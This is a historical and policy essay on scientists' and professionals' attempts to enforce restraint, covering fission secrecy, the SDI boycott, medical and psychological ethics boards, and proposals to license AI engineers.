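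Mirror life is unusually easy to give up, even for a distant technology. The WHO sees few foreseeable benefits, since chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

However, people who halt early have less evidence to go on. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that participants at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life were created. Fady's centre wants to fund low-risk experiments on whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria. The results could strengthen the norm or show that it is unnecessary, and either would be better than an argument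 that continues until the technology is close.

### How visible breaches and substitutes differ

| Condition | Flu pause, 2012–13 | Embryo editing, from 2015 | Mirror life, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Weak: signers thought their work safe | Strong that it is too early; split over a formal ban | Strong on whole organisms; split over ribosomes |
| Known membership | Mostly met: a small, specialised field | Not met: editing skills and fertility clinics are widespread | Mostly met for now |
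| Visible breaches | Fair: few suitable laboratories, and results worth publishing | Poor: confidants kept quiet until after the births | Unknown, with few ways to detect the work |
| A lever | Grants and journals | Reputation at first; prison in China later | Grants, though some funders have made no pledge |
| Bearable cost | Met for 60 days, strained after eight months | Low for most scientists, high for startups | Very low until the technology is close |
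| Few substitutes | Mostly met | Not met | Met for now |
| Outside backing | Strong in the United States | Strong but uneven: bans in many countries | Growing, mostly through advice and pledges |

He Jiankui wanted fame, so he announced that he had broken the norm against heritable editing. A company with paying customers might keep its work secret. Parents could want privacy, and an edited child looks like any other. Asimov counts more than 70 countries that have outlawed heritable editing, but a clinic could move to one that hasn't, much as Martin Cline took his gene therapy abroad in 1980. Flu research was easier to monitor because it needed high-containment laboratories, which governments already license and inspect.

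Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November 2026 that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. A test would help contain the organism after an escape, but preventing an escape requires someone to notice the project years earlier, while its researchers are still ordering unusual molecules.

Substitutes are scarce today because nobody can yet do the work. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and enable more people to attempt it. The two signers in Think Global Health thought that a determined group would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible, and that someone with moderate training could remove any safeguards built into the bacteria. Suppliers may be better able than fellow scientists to stop such a group. Many companies that make DNA to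 order already screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, and makers of mirror molecules could do the same while there are still few of them.

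## Physicists, chemists and weapons research, 1925 to 1986

Governments usually supported, or at least tolerated, restraint by the biologists who paused their work, but physicists who wanted to hold back weapons research often faced a government that wanted the weapon. In 1925, by contrast, American chemists favored a weapon more strongly than their president did.

### Chemists who opposed a ban on gas

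In June 1925 the United States and dozens of other countries signed the Geneva Protocol, promising not to use poison gas or germs in war. Less than seven weeks later the American Chemical Society (ACS), the country's largest society of chemists, publicly opposed ratifying it. The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925) reported that more than a thousand members, meeting in Los Angeles, had called the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety.

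The chemists had some evidence for their argument that gas was more humane than older weapons. British army figures, which historians now contest, suggested that only about 3% of gas casualties died of their injuries. But those casualties were mostly soldiers, many with masks, and nobody yet knew much about the lasting effects.

The Protocol would have had very little direct effect on chemists. It covered only the first use of gas in war, so countries could go on researching, testing and producing it (Meselson, 1969, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*). However, many chemists had a stake in the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was struggling to survive in peacetime. At least 500 ACS members had served in it during the First World War, and it had close ties to the chemical industry. These chemists feared that a country that had renounced gas would stop funding preparations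 for gas warfare.

The ACS lobbied every senator, and in December 1926 the Senate debated the Protocol without voting on it. It is hard to say how much the chemists influenced this outcome. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history, also lists the Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and veterans' groups among the opponents. The Coolidge administration did little to rally support and let eighteen months pass between signature and debate. In 1922 the Senate had approved a similar ban by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after it was signed. The ACS probably mattered most as a source of expert authority, because the White House had not brought in the army and navy to argue for ratification.

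The society changed its position in September 1970, after President Richard Nixon asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Nixon (1973), a chemist who was then president of the ACS, told the Senate that the society now wanted ratification without the exceptions the White House had claimed for tear gas and herbicides. He also reported that about 70% of its members worked in industry. The United States ratified the protocol in 1975.

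American forces did not use poison gas in the Second World War, although the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol banning it. Meselson attributed this restraint to the threat of retaliation, widespread abhorrence of gas, officers' doubts that it was useful, and the clear line the Protocol drew between gas and other weapons. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against people who had little ability to retaliate with gas. To the extent that anyone enforced the norm, armies did so by threatening retaliation, which no society of chemists could have done.

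### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. When every fission leads to two more, the eightieth doubling alone splits nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Whether anyone could build a bomb therefore depended heavily on the number of neutrons released per fission, which nobody had yet measured.

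Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed his efforts from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. When he raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in early 1939, Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality.

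On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the main French group. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that physicists might need to prevent publication and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable arrived, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

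By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi still disagreed, but said he would go along with the majority. He asked the journal to delay printing, one of the few times in this history that someone followed the norm despite objecting to it.

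When the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, so only the French still had to agree.

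Joliot's answer, after a week of cables, was to "publish now". According to Weart, his group had several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open, international science.
- If others broke the agreement, the French would lose credit for their discoveries, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- As far as they knew, two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were behind the plan. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.
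- They doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of German and Soviet hands.
- An American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already announced their result, so the secret seemed to be out.

Joliot's position was reasonable, since he expected industrial power long before a bomb and was right that nobody could build a practical bomb from tons of natural uranium, the only design then under discussion. But in its next paper, published on 22 April, his group estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began officially supported research.

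Weart thought the plan had come "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, since even full agreement would have left German physicists free to make the measurement themselves. Few laboratories could have done it that spring, though, so silence might have gained some months. The plan needed unanimity among competitors who could not check on each other, so any laboratory that remained unconvinced could defeat it by publishing.

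### Censorship through the journals in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists organise their own censorship, without government involvement.

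The most important secret that spring was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the absorption figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But Fermi agreed to keep it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him too.

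In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, still published a key step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, had proposed a committee under the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them.

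Breit's committee mailed the papers to its members for comment, cleared the harmless ones and held back the rest, which limited numbers of researchers could still read. Breit promised the authors eventual publication with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and congratulated scientists on their complete cooperation.

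The war explains much of the difference from 1939. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he, Lawrence, would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit's plan was also better designed, because it needed the agreement of a few editors instead of every laboratory. Nearly all important American physics papers went through a single journal, so an author who disagreed would have had trouble finding anywhere else to publish. The request came from a respected national body, and authors could expect credit later. The committee did not have to restrain people for long, because most physicists soon moved to war work. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of open research.

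The secrecy may have slowed German work on a reactor. German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and spent the war short of heavy water, which they chose instead. Weart thought that publishing the American measurement of carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But publication alone seems unlikely to have given Germany a bomb. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, notes that Nazi leaders gave other weapons priority in 1942 because the scientists could not show how to finish a bomb before the war ended. A working reactor would not have solved that problem by itself, though it might have made the leaders more interested.

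Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the *Physical Review*, took the silence as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder. Aidinoff and Kaiser also fault Szilard's plan for having no means of enforcement. That criticism is fair for 1939, but by the summer of 1940 the editors could enforce the rule by declining to print papers.

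Breit's committee is probably the best example in this period of scientists enforcing a norm on each other. But the norm restricted only the publication of fission research, and several of the people who kept that research secret went on to help build the bomb.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. Krieger writes that by April 1945 the Allies had definitive proof that Germany had no bomb, when they had none themselves. The Allies could have stopped then, but nearly everyone kept working, and the first test took place that July.

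Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. That condition prevented his departure from influencing anyone else. He later recalled that some scientists who shared his doubts stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they wanted to end the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists who didn't share his doubts were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

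The organised dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 seven scientists there, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The panel added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

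In July Szilard and 69 Chicago colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender and refused them. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it, and it did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

Neither group threatened to stop work, and by that summer the threat would have been weak. The Chicago scientists' main job had been to design reactors, which were already producing plutonium elsewhere. The scientists who could still have delayed the bomb were at Los Alamos, where dissent was much rarer.

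Secrecy made it harder for the two groups to act together. Groves divided the project into compartments so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Most staff could not have judged how far along the bomb was, whether Germany was still a competitor, or how many colleagues shared their doubts. Anyone who tried to find out risked a security investigation. The project had also cost about $2 billion, and scientists whose friends were fighting in the Pacific had a strong argument for finishing it.

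The scientists had not agreed beforehand what would count as a reason to stop. Those who joined because of Germany could have said so in writing in 1943 and promised to reconsider if the German effort failed. This might not have changed the outcome, but without a written statement each person had to raise the matter alone, in wartime, with an employer that was also the army.

After the war, dissent became riskier. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the FBI and a congressional committee targeted scientists who had organised for civilian control and disarmament. Anti-communist investigations hit young nuclear physicists harder than any other academic group, and classification rules made it hard for the accused to defend themselves.

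### The Göttingen Eighteen

In 1957, eighteen nuclear scientists in West Germany publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons. The government wanted to equip its new army with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and several scientists had already failed to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, out of it. Then Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the press that such weapons were merely a further development of artillery. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the protests that followed, reprints his remark.

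The scientists replied on 12 April. In their statement, translated as the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they explained that each tactical weapon had an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. They urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind and said none of them would help to make, test or use one. They also said they wanted to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy. The signers included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who wrote most of the statement.

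The statement embarrassed the government. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) described Adenauer rushing to assure his party that the scientists were meddling in matters they didn't understand. But he won the September election by a large margin. Parliament approved the nuclear equipment in March 1958, and Strauß ordered the first launchers in Washington the next month.

The eighteen's refusal was unlikely to stop him, because the government's plan did not need German bomb designers. The United States would supply the warheads, and West Germany would supply aircraft and missiles to carry them. Lutsch, in *The Persistent Legacy*, describes the country as the main host for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

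West Germany never built its own bomb, but its policy would probably have been much the same without the manifesto of the eighteen. The government had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. Krieger argues that it never aimed at an independent arsenal and could not have obtained one, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union closed off the remaining options with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

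The strongest case that the physicists' refusal had some effect concerns a secret plan. In early 1957 France offered to develop and produce warheads jointly with West Germany. If the two governments had gone ahead, they might have wanted German physicists, and the most famous of them would have been on record as refusing. The plan ended for other reasons, so nobody found out whether younger or less famous physicists would have taken the jobs.

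The eighteen signers lost little by refusing, and all of them gained prominence. *Protest of the physicists* (Lorenz, 2011), a study of their motives, treats moral responsibility as only one reason among many, alongside strategy and the politics of science. Some signers, including Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker, had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project and later encouraged the belief that they had never wanted to build a bomb, which Krieger calls a myth. Their public refusal in 1957 suited that account. It may still have been sincere, but it is weak evidence that scientists will refuse when refusing would harm them.

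They did change the public argument. Lorenz credits them with stimulating debate about nuclear arsenals and giving later protesters something to cite, and a national movement against nuclear weapons followed in 1958. Opposition to a German bomb has lasted. Analysts writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) still placed the few German advocates of a bomb on the fringes of the debate, and cited treaties, the constitution and public opinion as constraints. It is unclear how much of that opinion can be traced to 1957.

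### The boycott of Star Wars money

The largest refusal took place in the United States, after President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, partly based in space, in 1983. The government named it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most people called it Star Wars. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* put the planned research budget at $26 billion over five years.

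In spring 1985 the programme's science office began recruiting at universities. It quickly received some 3,000 inquiries and described the academic response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois, annoyed by this claim, started petitions that became a national pledge. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also objected that university researchers who took the money would lend the programme their institutions' prestige and help it win support in Congress.

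The pledge spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* reported in October 1985 that it had reached more than 40 campuses, and that most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* put the share of Princeton faculty who had signed at 75% in physics and 60% in mathematics. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. John Kogut of Illinois, one of the organisers, told the Los Angeles Times that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

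Few professions have been so widely willing to turn down money, and the refusal also fitted what physicists believed. In a survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 67% thought SDI very unlikely to protect the population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). A group that opposed the programme commissioned the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Believing that a shield won't work is also different from believing that research on it is dangerous, although Kogut argued both in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, where he said SDI would raise the chance of nuclear war and offer only imaginary protection.

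James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said that the pledge would have no impact. He had an interest in saying so, but the numbers mostly support his claim. If only one in ten of those 3,000 inquiries had led to a good proposal, the programme would have had 300 university projects. Most of its money went to companies and government laboratories anyway, whose staff the campus pledge did not cover. Lisbeth Gronlund, who had started the Cornell petition with David Wright, expected some effect but admitted that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. By the replacement calculation set out earlier, the programme lost little labour.

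A typical signer also gave up little. Someone who studied distant galaxies could promise to refuse missile-defence money they would never have sought. A laser physicist or a graduate student short of funds gave up more. Nobody seems to have counted how many signers turned down an actual offer, which would be much better evidence of commitment than the total number of signers.

Congress kept raising funding, from about $1.4 billion for 1985 to more than $3 billion for 1987, but each year it gave less than the administration requested, and the five-year total fell well short of $26 billion. Technical criticism from physicists probably contributed to those cuts, as did budget deficits and a dispute over whether testing would violate an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. There is no good way to separate the pledge's effect from that of the other criticism, much of which physicists would have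 made anyway.

The organisers might reply that they had always aimed to persuade, since they had written that they hoped to win over the public and Congress. The pledge made it difficult for officials to claim that scientists supported the programme, and it was more convincing than an ordinary petition because refusing money was evidence of sincerity. The campaign did fairly well as persuasion and seems to have changed the debate a good deal, but it seems to have had very little effect on the research.

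Jack Ruina shared the organisers' concern about SDI's goals but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about restricting university research or pressuring colleagues. The pledge bound only people who chose to sign, so it did not take away anyone's freedom. But a junior colleague would find it awkward to accept SDI money in a department where three-quarters of the professors had signed. Enforcement requires the kind of social pressure that worried Ruina. Physicists who wanted to stop the research, rather than just protest against it, would have needed much more of that pressure and would have had to defend using it against people who honestly disagreed.

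### How the cases score

| Condition | Gas, 1925 | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Manhattan Project, 1945 | Göttingen, 1957 | SDI, 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Not met: the ACS called gas humane | Weak: Fermi, Bohr and Joliot doubted a bomb | Strong once France was falling | Split, and hard to discuss | Strong among the signers | Strong that SDI would fail |
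| Known membership | Partly met | Mostly met: a few laboratories | Met through the journals | Known to the army, not to the staff | Met for senior scientists | Met on campus, poor in industry |
| Visible breaches | Clear in battle, hidden in laboratories | Clear: breaches were publications | Clear, and editors saw them first | Poor | Poor for secret work | Fair: university grants leave records |
| A lever | None used | Access to unpublished results | Publication | Labour, which almost nobody withheld | Expertise the government did not need | Labour and prestige |
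| Bearable cost | Low | High: credit and funding | Low: credit deferred | High: career and suspicion of disloyalty | Very low | Low for most |
| Few substitutes | Not met | Weak: Germany could repeat the work | Weak abroad, good at home | Not met | Not met: American warheads | Not met |
| Outside backing | Split: president for the ban, Chemical Warfare Service against | None | National Research Council | Hostile | Hostile government, some public support | Hostile administration, divided Congress |

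Breit's committee was the most successful of these groups, and the only one whose norm helped its government's military plans. Scientists who refused to work on a weapon had little chance of stopping it while their government could hire other people or, as in West Germany, get the warheads from an ally. The fission scientists of 1940 could control what American journals printed because the editors supported them. They might also have slowed the research itself during a few months in 1939, when only a handful of laboratories could do the decisive experiment and no government was yet paying for a bomb.

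## What licensed professions have been able to enforce

The physicists who refused weapons work could not stop other physicists from taking it. A licensing board can stop doctors, lawyers or civil engineers from practising, because the government makes unlicensed practice illegal and lets the board decide who holds a licence. The board investigates complaints, holds hearings, and can fine people or suspend or revoke their licences.

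The board's rules bind everyone in the occupation, whoever employs them. If a surgeon refuses to do something the board forbids, the hospital gains little by hiring another surgeon, because the same rule binds the replacement. At least within one state, the share of refusers an employer can replace (s in the earlier calculation) therefore falls towards zero.

Losing a licence is also costly enough to deter people who are unlikely to be caught. Suppose a licence raises a doctor's income by $200,000 a year for 20 years, or $4 million in total, ignoring interest. If someone offers the doctor $5,000 for a day's forbidden work, a one-in-800 chance of losing the licence cancels the gain.

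Executions and military interrogations are hard tests of this power, because the governments that back the licences also wanted the professionals' help.

### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest society of American doctors, bars members from taking part in executions, but it can't revoke a licence. The North Carolina Medical Board can, and in January 2007 it adopted most of the AMA's rule. Doctors could be present at an execution, as state law required, but they risked discipline if they did more to help.

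The state needed doctors at the time. *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* (2009), a decision of the Supreme Court of North Carolina, recounts that a federal judge had let an execution go ahead in 2006 after officials promised that a nurse and a doctor would monitor the prisoner's consciousness. After the board's announcement, the warden asked doctors who worked for the prison system to take part, and every one he contacted refused because they did not want to risk discipline. The judges described the result as a "de facto moratorium".

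The board had not yet punished anyone, so the threat alone seems to have been enough. The warden had reason to stress the threat, since the prison department was suing to remove it, and some of the doctors may have objected to executions anyway. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a professional body can deter people from doing work their government wants done.

The board lost the case in May 2009 by four votes to three. A 1909 law required a doctor at every execution, and the majority held that the legislature had meant the doctor to attend in a professional capacity. According to *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009), the board's policy was the only one of its kind in the country. The AMA's president objected that the court, rather than the profession, was now setting doctors' ethics. But a board that gets its power from the legislature cannot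 easily punish doctors for doing what the legislature requires.

The board played only a small part in stopping executions in North Carolina. The last execution took place in August 2006, five months before the board acted. In late January 2007 a judge halted all executions in a separate case about how officials had approved the procedure. The UNC School of Government listed the board's threat as one of several legal obstacles, and executions did not resume when the court removed that threat.

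In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology turned to certification as a way to discourage anaesthesiologists from taking part in lethal injections. As a private body that certifies specialists, it did not need a legislature's permission. Its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explained that it could revoke the certificate of anyone who took part. KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* noted that losing certification would keep an anaesthesiologist out of most hospitals.

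That is a severe penalty, but the board has to learn who took part, and many states keep the names secret. Nine years later, Missouri was still assuring the courts that its medical team for one execution would include a board-certified anaesthesiologist, according to *Physician Participation in Lethal Injection* (2019). The state evidently expected to find one, though its assurance doesn't prove that one attended.

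Licensing boards elsewhere have rarely intervened when doctors take part in executions. O'Reilly (2010) reported that no American medical board had ever disciplined a doctor over an execution, and that only seven death-penalty states had adopted the AMA's code. When doctors in Georgia filed a complaint against a colleague, the board dismissed it. Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged* reported that the prison department then sought a law to prevent such challenges.

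Doctors and ethicists also disagree about whether taking part in executions is wrong. A doctor who finds a vein quickly may spare a prisoner a good deal of pain. *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions*, the study behind O'Reilly's figures, questioned whether boards should intervene when a doctor takes part to relieve suffering. According to The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), two ethicists argued that revoking certificates went too far but accepted that private societies could censure or expel members.

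Executions have increased across the country. Eleven states executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009, according to ABC11's *3 states are set to hold executions on the same day* (2026). Florida alone had carried out a record 20 in 2026 by 19 November, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026). Many states can carry out executions without doctors. Only about half of the states with executions in 2010 required a doctor to be present, and even North Carolina's procedure allowed nurses and paramedics to give the injections.

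Tennessee halted executions in 2026. In May, officials called off an execution after staff spent more than an hour looking for a second vein and a doctor then tried to insert a central line. The prisoner's sister filed an ethics complaint against the doctor (ABC News, *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics*, 2026), but the state keeps such cases confidential unless it files charges. Dozens of the state's medical professionals told the governor that health workers should not help with executions (Sweeney, *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics*, 2026). The governor stopped executions only after another prisoner, Christa Pike, survived two doses of the drug on 30 September.

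### Psychologists and interrogations

After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists helped the CIA and the US military interrogate detainees. Two of them designed the CIA's programme, which included waterboarding. States license psychologists, but a private society, the American Psychological Association (APA), writes the profession's ethics code, and many state boards base their rules on that code.

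In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force on the ethics of psychologists' work in national-security interrogations. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. The task force met for a weekend in June and concluded that psychologists could ethically help with these interrogations, so long as they took no part in torture. The APA's board adopted the report within days under emergency powers, without waiting for the larger council that normally sets policy.

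Doctors' societies took the opposite view. In 2006 the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would rely on psychologists, so the doctors' refusal increased demand for another profession.

APA members kept objecting. In a 2008 referendum, about 59% of those who voted supported barring psychologists from working at sites that violated international law, except on behalf of detainees. The APA's leaders accepted the result as policy but did not make it an enforceable part of the ethics code.

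The APA hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, in 2014 after a journalist published e-mails between its officials and the government. Hoffman's report, released in July 2015, concluded that the APA's ethics director and other officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the 2005 guidelines loose. The report found that their main motive was to please the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists. Several of the people he criticised disputed these findings and sued for defamation.

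In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national-security interrogations. The military withdrew psychologists from detainee operations at Guantánamo Bay within months, so the ban had a real effect. But it came more than a decade after the worst abuses and six years after President Obama ended the CIA's programme. By then the government needed psychologists' help much less, so it gave up much less by respecting the ban.

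Licensing was even less effective. In 2011 the Texas licensing board dismissed a complaint against one of the two designers of the CIA interrogation programme. The APA couldn't discipline him because he had already left it. In 2013 the APA closed a complaint against a psychologist who had worked at Guantánamo without bringing charges, more than six years after the case began. Ethics officials who want to keep a powerful client happy can write a weak norm and then conclude that nobody has broken it.

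AI researchers have a similar problem, since their largest employers also sponsor their conferences and employ many of their leading figures.

### Attempts to license software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. ACM, the computing society, came out against licensing in 1999. Its leaders thought licensing was premature because nobody had established a body of knowledge that would make software reliable. They also thought a licence would give the public false confidence. In 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society, partly because it thought the project's guide to software engineering knowledge was leading towards licensing.

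A national exam followed only in 2013. Its first five sittings drew a total of 81 candidates, and the council of state boards that ran it dropped it after April 2019. Few programmers had any reason to take it, because Texas, like many other states, exempts employees who work on their own company's products. A software engineer at a large company could spend a career without needing a licence, so the threat of losing one would deter almost nothing.

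In early 2024, the British Computer Society (BCS), Britain's professional body for computing, proposed that everyone in a high-stakes AI role should be a registered professional who meets independent standards, FutureScot reported. It also wanted safe ways to report unethical management. Its campaign followed the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software showed money missing. In a BCS survey, 19% of IT professionals said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the previous year.

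BCS awards Chartered status and can take it away, but its president, Alastair Revell, said "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". Turner's *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be ‘Struck Off’ Like Doctors?* reports that he wanted the government to make Chartered status a licence to practise in areas such as AI. BCS would gain members and influence from such a licence, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to dismiss it.

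The Post Office Horizon scandal only partly supports the case for a professional register. A register might have given engineers who knew about the software's faults more reason to speak up. But the Post Office's lawyers, who already belonged to licensed professions, brought many of the prosecutions.

Deciding who would need a licence is also hard, because people enter AI from many backgrounds. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, a policy specialist, suggested in the Law Gazette that Britain regulate anyone paid to develop AI systems, whatever their job title. British financial regulation works in a similar way. Their proposal would cover employees whom Texas exempts, and a frontier company could not avoid it by calling its engineers researchers.

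### Sharma's case for licensing AI engineers

In 2025 the legal scholar Sharma, in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, made the most detailed argument for an American licence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Harmful AI usually comes from bad engineering decisions. Developers built hundreds of tools for COVID-19, for example, some within four weeks, and a review of 62 that read lung scans found none fit for clinical use.
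2. Buyers can't judge these systems, regulators lack expertise and speed, and injured people struggle to win lawsuits.
3. Engineers have the expertise, and many want to do good, but they work for companies under pressure to release products quickly.
4. A licence would give engineers a duty to the public and a reason to refuse bad orders, since obeying them could end a career.
5. Medicine, law and accounting show that professions can set standards and discipline their members.
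6. The federal government should therefore require a licence to build commercial AI products and create a board to enforce standards.

The premise about bad engineering fits the COVID-19 tools better than it fits dangerous capabilities, because a model that copies itself could be very well engineered. Sharma does expect professionals to refuse some projects outright, and gives medicine's rule against taking part in executions as an example, but the history of that rule is less encouraging than the example suggests.

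Sharma's proposal would also exempt research laboratories and open-source communities, much as a scientist studying a new treatment isn't practising medicine. Only people who build products for the public would need a licence. Lena, who wants to train self-copying models in an ordinary data centre, might not need one until her employer had something to sell, which could be too late for the most dangerous work.

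Courts usually judge professionals by what competent colleagues would have done. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that this standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and hasn't agreed on good practice. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that licensing would push the field to settle its standards. That is a fair answer for basic errors, such as testing a model on the wrong data. But a standard based on custom also protects customary practices that are dangerous. If every frontier company trained models in the same risky way, an engineer could defend the practice by pointing to the other companies. The licensing board would need explicit prohibitions, and engineers would first have to agree on what to prohibit.

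Practitioners who control a board may keep competitors out and go easy on their friends. Sharma accepts that medical boards have done both, and that they are short of staff and money. To prevent this, Sharma proposes generous funding, open proceedings, a board split equally between AI practitioners and outsiders, and possibly enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. Antitrust law would also limit what the board could do. These safeguards would probably help, but they would bring the scheme closer to ordinary government regulation, which Sharma considers too slow and too easy for industry to influence.

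**Work moving abroad.** Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, found an earlier draft appealing but was not sure it was feasible. Readers replied that people can download models made anywhere, and that a licence in one country would do little about a danger to everyone. Turner and Goodman think high standards would help Britain compete on quality. That is plausible for medical software, where hospitals want assurance, but less so for a company racing to build the most capable model. A country could require licensed engineers for every AI product sold there, including foreign ones, but that wouldn't cover a model its developer used only internally.

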